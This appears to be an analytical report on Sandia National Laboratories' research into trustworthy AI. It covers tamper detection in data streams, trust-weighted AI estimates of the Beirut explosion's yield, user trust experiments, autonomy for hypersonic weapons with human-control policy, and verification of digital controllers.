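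Gary Saavedra's project on online tampering, one of the LDRD highlights Feddema chose for fiscal 2021, aimed to detect attacks as they arrived in a stream of data, without changing the model. Most defenses instead try to make the model harder to fool. According to Feddema, the project was also distinctive because it would use the sequence of inputs, which holds more information than any single example, and would describe several kinds of attack in one mathematical framework.

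Detecting tampering without altering the model suits a laboratory that needs evidence for each change to a system, because an altered model has to be tested again. Examining records in sequence can also help, since a thousand slightly unusual network records that all deviate in the same direction might be an attempt to shift what the model classifies as normal, even though any one of them would mean little.

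But data also changes without tampering, as new vehicles appear on the road, sensors age and users change their habits. A detector has to distinguish these changes from an attack, and an attacker who works slowly can make the attack look like ordinary drift. Even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would give analysts 1,000 false alarms a day if the detector checked a million records daily. Sandia does not appear to have published a final report, and Feddema's slide gives only the aims, so it is not known whether Saavedra's method handles any of these problems.

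Smith, Martinez and colleagues address a different stage, testing before a system enters service. All six are Sandia researchers, but their article lists no funder, so it may not be LDRD work. They adapt red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team examines the computers and data pipeline around the model, how the model performs in conditions it may encounter, and how well it resists deliberate attack. Testers also consider how the model will go out of date as its data changes, a concern similar to Feddema's complaint that little research dealt with streaming models.

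The most useful part for a buyer is a table of what testers need. It rates training data, evaluation data and the model's source code as "critical" for judging performance, and the trained model as critical for testing attacks. Documentation rates only "medium," yet testers typically receive the documentation and the finished system, so they often lack the most important items. The article recommends that the final report list everything the team could not assess. It is a starting point and does not include a trial on a real system.

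### PARADIGM and the Beirut explosion

Generative AI combines these problems because its output is often a judgment in words with no obvious error bar. The PARADIGM project aimed to increase trust in such models by combining them with a symbolic reasoning engine, software that applies rules drawn from experts (Sandia National Laboratories, *PARADIGM*). Its main published result is a narrower, more concrete test. With LDRD funding, Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues estimated the size of the explosion at the port of Beirut on August 4, 2020, when about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate blew up after a warehouse fire (*Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation*, 2025).

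The team gave 685 panoramic street photographs to Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model that can interpret images. For each location, the model assigned a probability to each of nine damage levels, from none to complete destruction. Each level corresponds to a range of blast pressure, and a standard engineering formula relates pressure to distance and explosive yield. The researchers could then work out which yields would have caused the damage seen at each distance.

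They combined this evidence with seismic waves, the size of the crater, and satellite radar images that show where buildings changed. Ordinary Bayesian statistics multiplies the likelihoods of the four kinds of evidence together, which counts each at full strength even if its model is poor. Patel and colleagues raised each likelihood to a power, or "trust weight," between 0 and 1:

probability of yield Y ∝ prior(Y) × L₁(Y)^w₁ × L₂(Y)^w₂ × L₃(Y)^w₃ × L₄(Y)^w₄

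The calculation estimates the weights, which must sum to 1, along with the yield. Trust here refers to a property of the statistics rather than the user's state of mind.

| Evidence | Most likely yield (kilotons of TNT) | 95 percent interval | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crater | 0.34 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.344 |
| Seismic waves | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.71 | 0.281 |
| Street photographs read by AI | 0.28 | 0.03 to 1.97 | 0.221 |
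| Satellite radar | 0.26 | 0.02 to 2.08 | 0.154 |
| All four combined | 0.34 | 0.11 to 1.00 | |

The headline estimate of 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons runs from the most likely value to the average, so it is not a margin of error. The 95 percent interval is 0.11 to 1.00 kilotons.

That interval is wider than the one from seismic waves alone, partly because of the weights. Four equally informative sources that agree would normally halve the width of the interval, but with a weight of one quarter each they count as a single source. This weighting protects against false precision when the models are wrong, but it also means the Beirut result doesn't show that adding AI-read photographs narrows an estimate. The photographs alone rule out almost no yields below the assumed maximum of 2.75 kilotons. They also date from 4 to 72 days after the blast, when cleanup had begun.

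Sandia National Laboratories says in its 2025 annual report that the analysis found the photographs more reliable than the radar. The photographs did have a higher average weight, but the ranges of the two weights overlap substantially, and many combinations of weights fit about equally well. Although the radar had a low weight, removing it changed the result more than removing any other source.

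Patel and colleagues find it compelling that the crater and the seismic waves give the same most likely yield, but this agreement depends heavily on which crater diameter and seismic magnitude are used. Their crater formula makes yield proportional to the cube of the diameter. They fitted an ellipse of 108 by 47 meters, equivalent to a circle 71 meters wide, but they also cite an earlier figure of 140 meters, which would give about 2.7 kilotons. For the seismic estimate, a group of neural networks estimated the magnitude at 4.5, while the seismic networks had recorded 3.3 to 3.9. By the paper's conversion, even 3.9 would imply only about 0.06 kilotons.

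Other researchers' estimates are mostly higher. *Explosion analysis from images* (2020) lists an early German estimate of 0.8 to 1.1 kilotons, based on sound and seismic waves, and another from social media videos with a best value of 0.50 and an upper limit of 1.12. Of the seven earlier ranges that Patel and colleagues collect, four begin at 0.5, above the top of their own headline range. An analysis of images gave 0.3 to 0.5, and an analysis of the mushroom cloud gave 0.2 to 0.4. Sandia's 95 percent interval overlaps all seven ranges, so its estimate is plausible, but it does not settle which group is right, and the true yield is unknown.

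The better evidence for the method comes from simulations, where the team knew the true value. The 95 percent intervals still contained it close to 95 percent of the time when the team introduced outliers, biased data and wrong labels. Patel and colleagues say that real use of the AI part would first require sets of expert-graded images.

### When users can adjust the algorithm

People still have to interpret even a well-tested estimate. Laura Matzen, a Sandia researcher who studies how people interpret data, led an LDRD project that tested what happens when users can see how an algorithm works and change its settings. Many designers expect both features to help.

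Researchers varied how transparent and adjustable an algorithm was while participants used it to help analyze seismic data. According to Sandia National Laboratories, participants who could change the settings often chose ones that matched their own mistaken assumptions about the data. The algorithm then produced a wrong answer that agreed with them, and they trusted it highly. How trustworthy people thought the algorithm was often was unrelated to whether it improved their work.

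This is the program's most troubling finding for anyone who hopes to earn users' trust by giving them control, because what looks to the user like a second opinion is really her own. But Sandia doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effects, and no paper on the experiment appears to be public. It is therefore impossible to say how often this happened or whether professional seismic analysts would do the same.

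Matzen's earlier experiments give some support to the broader point. The talk *When Does Seeing Become Believing* (Matzen, 2022) describes one in which 210 people searched images with the help of mock AI output that was between 50 and 95 percent accurate. People did better overall with a more accurate aid, but they were also worse at overruling it when it was wrong. In another test, people looked for cooling towers, a possible sign of nuclear activity. Wrong output did not hurt the experts' performance, but novices were more likely to go along with it. The talk does not identify the funding for these experiments.

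In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) suggest why people's words and actions differ. In their model, a person decides whether to rely on an AI by weighing how trustworthy it seems against the perceived risk of doing without it. A driver may doubt her navigation system and still follow it because she trusts her own sense of direction even less. Relying on the AI is appropriate if it really does offer better prospects than the alternative. A questionnaire about the AI alone would not measure the perceived risk of doing without it, and an experiment that never varied that risk would not show how it affects reliance.

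How a system displays uncertainty can also change decisions. In the same talk, Matzen described an experiment in which participants facing an imaginary wildfire chose whether to pay to evacuate or risk losing their house, with real money at stake. More of them evacuated when they saw the probability as a grid of icons than when they read it as a number, and house-shaped icons prompted more evacuations than plain squares. A later LDRD project, also led by Matzen, tested hazard maps on both the public and members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, DOE's responders to radiological emergencies. The map's design consistently changed how risky the situation seemed to both groups. Even a perfectly calibrated probability can therefore lead to different choices depending on how it is displayed, and which choice is better depends on the cost of an unnecessary evacuation.

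## How has the research been applied to weapons, vehicles and infrastructure?

Two of Sandia's mission campaigns, the temporary LDRD investment areas meant to put research into practice, are directly relevant to trustworthy AI. The first aimed to build AI into hypersonic weapons. The second uses AI only as a tool to check ordinary digital controllers.

### Autonomy for Hypersonics

A hypersonic weapon flies at least five times as fast as sound. The type that Sandia tests rides a rocket into space, separates from it and glides through the upper atmosphere to its target. Planning one test launch takes weeks, according to Sandia National Laboratories, so it is unclear how useful the weapons would be against a target that moves or appears suddenly. Autonomy for Hypersonics, Sandia's first mission campaign, aimed to use AI to plan a deployed weapon's flight in minutes. Sandia planned the campaign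 to last six and a half years, starting in 2018.

Lacy, in *Autonomous Hypersonics* (2018), explains the research through a "sense-think-act" loop. A thermostat runs a simple version when it measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Hypersonic vehicles could already act on their own, but they followed rules that engineers programmed before launch and depended on GPS for accuracy at the end of the flight. Sandia wanted them to sense more of their surroundings and work out a response. According to Lacy, they might have to respond to a newly assigned target, a moving target, a countermeasure that appears during the flight, or unexpected flight conditions.

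Sandia says that a person reviews and approves the plan, and that someone monitoring the flight can switch off the vehicle's ability to correct its own course. Being able to switch it off gives people less control than it might seem to, because the vehicle would correct itself in milliseconds while travelling a mile or more every second. If a person took ten seconds to notice a bad correction and respond, the vehicle would already have travelled at least ten miles.

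Sandia also formed Autonomy New Mexico (AutonomyNM), a research coalition with eight universities, including Stanford, Purdue and the University of New Mexico. LDRD and Sandia's Academic Alliance program paid for its research. Alex Roesler, the Sandia manager who led the coalition, warned that an algorithm developed for a car would not work in a high-speed aircraft. McEntire (2021) gave some reasons in *Autonomy for Hypersonics*, a talk at a weapons conference. Car companies have large labeled datasets, and their systems mostly need to recognize broad classes, such as cars and pedestrians. A weapon may have to identify one particular object from far away by radar or infrared, with little training data and no network connection. McEntire also says commercial systems have a "large tolerance for error," though this claim is hard to accept for a car driving among pedestrians.

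One of the coalition's goals was to compress 12 hours of calculation into a millisecond on a small onboard computer, a speedup of about 43 million. Developers can approach this by running many simulated flights on a supercomputer in advance and training a model on the results, so that the vehicle needs to do only a quick calculation. Lacy describes a plan like this.

The vehicle's behavior then depends on the simulations. If they leave out a countermeasure, the model isn't trained to handle it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy for Hypersonics Mission Campaign* therefore lists as research needs both synthetic training data and "the mathematics and tools" to assure that such data will produce robust, secure algorithms. Sandia's uncertainty researchers face the same problem of unfamiliar cases.

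### What the campaign demonstrated

New algorithms were to go through increasingly realistic tests, first in simulation, then on a slow aircraft, and finally on a rocket flying at hypersonic speed. McEntire said in an earlier talk that AutonomyNM had about 4,000 square feet of indoor drone space for the slow flights. Its motion-capture system could locate a drone to within a millimeter.

McEntire's slides and Sandia National Laboratories' *A4H Abstract* (2021) make it possible to separate some results from aims.

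| Work | Reported by late 2021 | Still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | An automated planner had moved to test flights paid for by customers | Plans within minutes for deployed weapons |
| Vehicle control | A control system worked during a hypersonic wind tunnel test, and control algorithms had moved to customer-funded flights | An onboard library of tested maneuvers |
| Target recognition | "State-of-the-art accuracy," with no figure | High accuracy with synthetic training data and little onboard power |
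| Interception modeled on dragonflies | An early project had produced algorithms | A demonstration on real hardware |
| Defense by a team of slower vehicles against a hypersonic attacker | No result listed | Coping with lost messages and lost teammates |

The customer-funded flights are the best evidence that the campaign produced something useful, because sponsors outside LDRD chose to pay for them. But Sandia doesn't appear to have published the results of the flights or a closing report on the campaign. *Ongoing Work*, a page on Sandia's autonomy website, has one paper about guiding fixed-wing aircraft and one video. It is therefore unknown whether planning time ever fell from weeks to minutes. Sandia could just as easily have published so little because the results are secret as because the work failed.

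### Human control over targeting

Feddema's 2021 slides list a "desire to reduce or remove human in the loop" as a feature of automatic target recognition for the military. They do not specify whether that human labels images, confirms a target or approves a strike. This desire applies to a task in which the AI is especially likely to be wrong, because adversaries disguise their equipment.

Some organizations want an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or at least regulation, on ethical grounds (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues more narrowly that AI should inform lethal decisions but not make them, because it matches patterns and cannot judge what a person in a window intends to do. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team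 all pointed to an approaching enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or the open ocean. A hypersonic vehicle spends most of its flight in such a place, so his objection is weak against software that steers it and stronger against software that picks a new ground target late in the flight, when the target may be one of several trucks on a road. His own story also shows that a person can be wrong when every source agrees. The case for human control must therefore rest on responsibility as well as accuracy, and Ramos took responsibility at once when he told his commander that the decision had been his.

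Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The latest version clearly in the public record, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that the people who authorize or operate such weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

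The directive addresses only part of the objection. It keeps people responsible, but it does not require anyone to approve each strike, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Defense Department decides what counts as "appropriate." The directive also applies to that department and not to Sandia, which belongs to the Department of Energy, although it would cover a weapon the military developed from Sandia's research.

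The directive would treat such a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A planner that drafts a route to a target chosen by an officer does not meet that test, but a vehicle that found its own second target would. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover software that commands weapons, which could bring in some mission planning systems. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version.

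One project in Sandia's hypersonics campaign looked for ways to help military users create, evaluate and change missile flight plans with automated software, so that the user, the commander and the software all work from the same picture of the mission. An officer with minutes to review a plan could steer the software toward a mistaken assumption and then trust the result, as participants did in the LDRD seismic experiment.

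### Why digital controllers are hard to check

A digital controller is a small computer built into a machine to do a job such as pointing a satellite's antenna or closing a valve. The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems campaign looks for better evidence that such controllers behave as intended, including under attack. It covers nuclear weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and individual pieces of infrastructure such as nuclear power generators. The campaign has $45 million over seven years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024).

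Testing alone can't give engineers enough evidence about a digital device. A spring that carries slightly more weight usually stretches slightly more, so an engineer can test it with a few weights and infer the rest. But in a digital device, changing a single bit can cause completely different behavior. Engineers also can't test every case, because a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A memory of fewer than 300 bits, or about 37 bytes, can have more states than there are particles in the observable universe.

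In *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a Sandia poster that lists no funding program, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues propose using mathematical proof to verify controllers. An engineer writes a precise model of the controller and uses software to prove that it meets a requirement in every possible state. Safety requirements for weapons suit this method because they specify what must always or never happen. Weapon controllers have stricter requirements than most commercial devices, but they are often simpler, which makes proofs more practical.

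A proof covers only the model, and the real chip may differ from it because of a manufacturing defect or tampering. The campaign's researchers therefore also study how to confirm that hardware matches its design. They collect proofs, test results and other evidence in an "assurance case," a structured argument that ties each claim about the controller to its evidence.

### Combining proofs about components

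The campaign calls the problem of combining such evidence "digital composition." Suppose a controller has ten components with 1,000 possible states each. The controller then has up to 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, combinations of states, too many to check one by one. If engineers can check the components separately, they need to examine only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 states.

The components affect one another, so a proof about one has to include assumptions about the others. For example, an engineer might prove that a controller closes a valve within 20 milliseconds of a dangerous pressure reading, provided a reading arrives every 10 milliseconds. Another proof shows that the sensor always delivers readings on that schedule. Together, the proofs establish that the valve will close in time after a dangerous reading. If a supplier replaces the sensor, the engineer has to check only the new sensor and can keep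 the proof about the controller.

This works only if the proofs fit together. If the sensor's proof assumes that the controller works, and the controller's proof assumes that the sensor works, the argument may be circular and both components could fail. John Bender led an LDRD project that developed technology to ensure that requirements proved for components still hold when engineers combine them. Sandia reports that on one mission system, an analysis that had run out of memory after eight hours could finish in a minute.

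That is at least 480 times faster, though the true factor is unknown because the original analysis never finished. The speedup exceeds the campaign's goal of a hundredfold improvement, but it is a single result on an unnamed system. It also may not include the time engineers spend dividing a system into parts and writing down the assumptions. Systems with tightly connected parts would probably benefit less. Sandia is now moving the method into the software tools of NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program.

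Composition is also harder because specialists in different fields describe risks in different terms. Another project, Jabberwocky, addresses this problem. In its first year it produced a method for building a common vocabulary that the campaign's other projects can use.

### Attackers and small faults

Reliability engineers often multiply the probabilities of independent faults, so two faults that each have a one-in-a-million chance should occur together about once in a trillion times. That figure is meaningless if an attacker can cause both faults on purpose. The campaign's second problem is therefore to model what an intelligent adversary wants and can do. In its harder test, the adversary has a nation's resources and up to one insider, which may be a person or something digital, such as a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions).

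Laura Swiler and Kasimir Gabert lead a project on attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take from a first weakness to a serious failure. LDRD researchers developed such graphs for computer networks in the 1990s, and the new project extends them to the hardware and software inside a single system. The graphs can show where one defense would block several attacks. For instance, if three routes require a false software update, protecting the update process blocks all three. A related project, Semi-Automated Vulnerability Exploration, aims to automate checking whether an attacker could carry out such steps.

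The third problem is finding which small faults could grow into major failures. Radiation may flip one bit in a satellite's memory without doing any harm, but the same flip combined with a slight timing delay could make the controller miss a command. There are far too many such combinations to investigate them all. The TRACE project built software that scans a system, estimates which chains of events could lead to serious harm and ranks possible fixes. The team presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Sandia doesn't report how often the software fails to detect a dangerous chain.

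### A shared satellite testbed

Most of these projects use the same example, a satellite experiment called SIDLOC (Spacecraft Identification and Localization). The Libre Space Foundation and its partner FORTH led the experiment, which launched in July 2024 on the Ariane 6 rocket and broadcast a radio signal that identifies a satellite and helps locate it. According to Sandia's *Research Roadmap & Testbed*, Sandia's version includes the public design files, two physical copies of the main circuit boards, and a state machine, which models the controller's possible conditions and what moves it between them. Sandia is also building software that imitates parts of the device.

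Because SIDLOC's design is open, outside researchers can check the work, which they could not do with a weapon component. Sharing one design also makes it easier to compare methods and combine their results. But SIDLOC is simpler than many of the systems Sandia cares about, and a team could tune its method to this one device, so Sandia may also test the methods on hidden examples.

The campaign's test team has set three exercises. In the first, researchers get two weeks to reassess a controller after a surprise such as a new threat. In the second, they get six months to build a controller with changed requirements and as much assurance as they can manage. In the third, they try to build a completely secure controller at any cost. Sandia assumes this is impossible but sets it as a target.

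### AI as a tool for checking controllers

STRATA, another of the campaign's projects, uses large language models to help build the system models that such analyses need. Otherwise, engineers have to spend a lot of time working out from design documents how the parts of a system connect and control one another. The team also uses the language models to look for unexpected vulnerabilities and studies how the level of detail in a system model affects the results of an analysis.

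If a language model leaves out a connection between two components, a later analysis could correctly conclude that the system model is safe even though the real system is not. An invented connection is less harmful because it mainly wastes an engineer's time. Sandia reports that STRATA dramatically reduces the time and resources needed but gives no figures for the savings or for errors, so it is unclear how much checking the system models still require.

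This work does not provide assurance for AI itself. The campaign's white paper, its call for proposals for fiscal 2026 and its entries in the 2025 annual report do not mention any controller with a learned component, such as a neural network. Its testbeds run state machines, which follow rules written by people. The campaign's broad definition of digital technology does not exclude neural networks, but its methods would not transfer easily to them, because an engineer can state precisely when a valve must close, while nobody has an equally precise definition of which images show a tank. Sandia's separate proposal for certifying drones and other embodied AI comes closer to addressing that problem but is still at an early stage.

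### Robots, satellites and the power grid

A smaller LDRD project, led by Steve Buerger, tested a new way for robots to navigate. Many robots store a detailed geometric map of their surroundings, which takes up a lot of memory in a large building. Buerger's team had a four-legged robot map objects instead and recognize them later by features such as type, color, shape and size. A map might record a red cabinet and two chairs in place of thousands of measured points. According to Sandia, the robot performed about as well as with traditional methods and used much less memory.

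The approach suits places with little training data, and people can describe the robot's missions in terms of the objects around it, which could make its plans easier for a user to check. Sandia doesn't say how much memory the approach saves, or how well the robot performs when furniture is moved or a corridor has many identical doors. The project shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not yet how reliable it would be in an emergency, one of the uses Sandia has in mind.

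LDRD has also funded hardware to run AI in space, where radiation can disrupt electronics. The Radiation-Hardened Edge Processing Grand Challenge developed radiation-resistant memory devices that perform calculations where they store the data, which saves the energy needed to move it to a separate processor. The project attracted more than $20 million in further funding, including Defense Department money for space-ready prototypes. Such hardware does not correct errors in the AI model itself, such as confusing a decoy with a missile.

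Sandia National Laboratories has announced a system that uses generative AI to detect and locate cyber and physical threats to the power grid. Sandia has not said whether LDRD funded the work.
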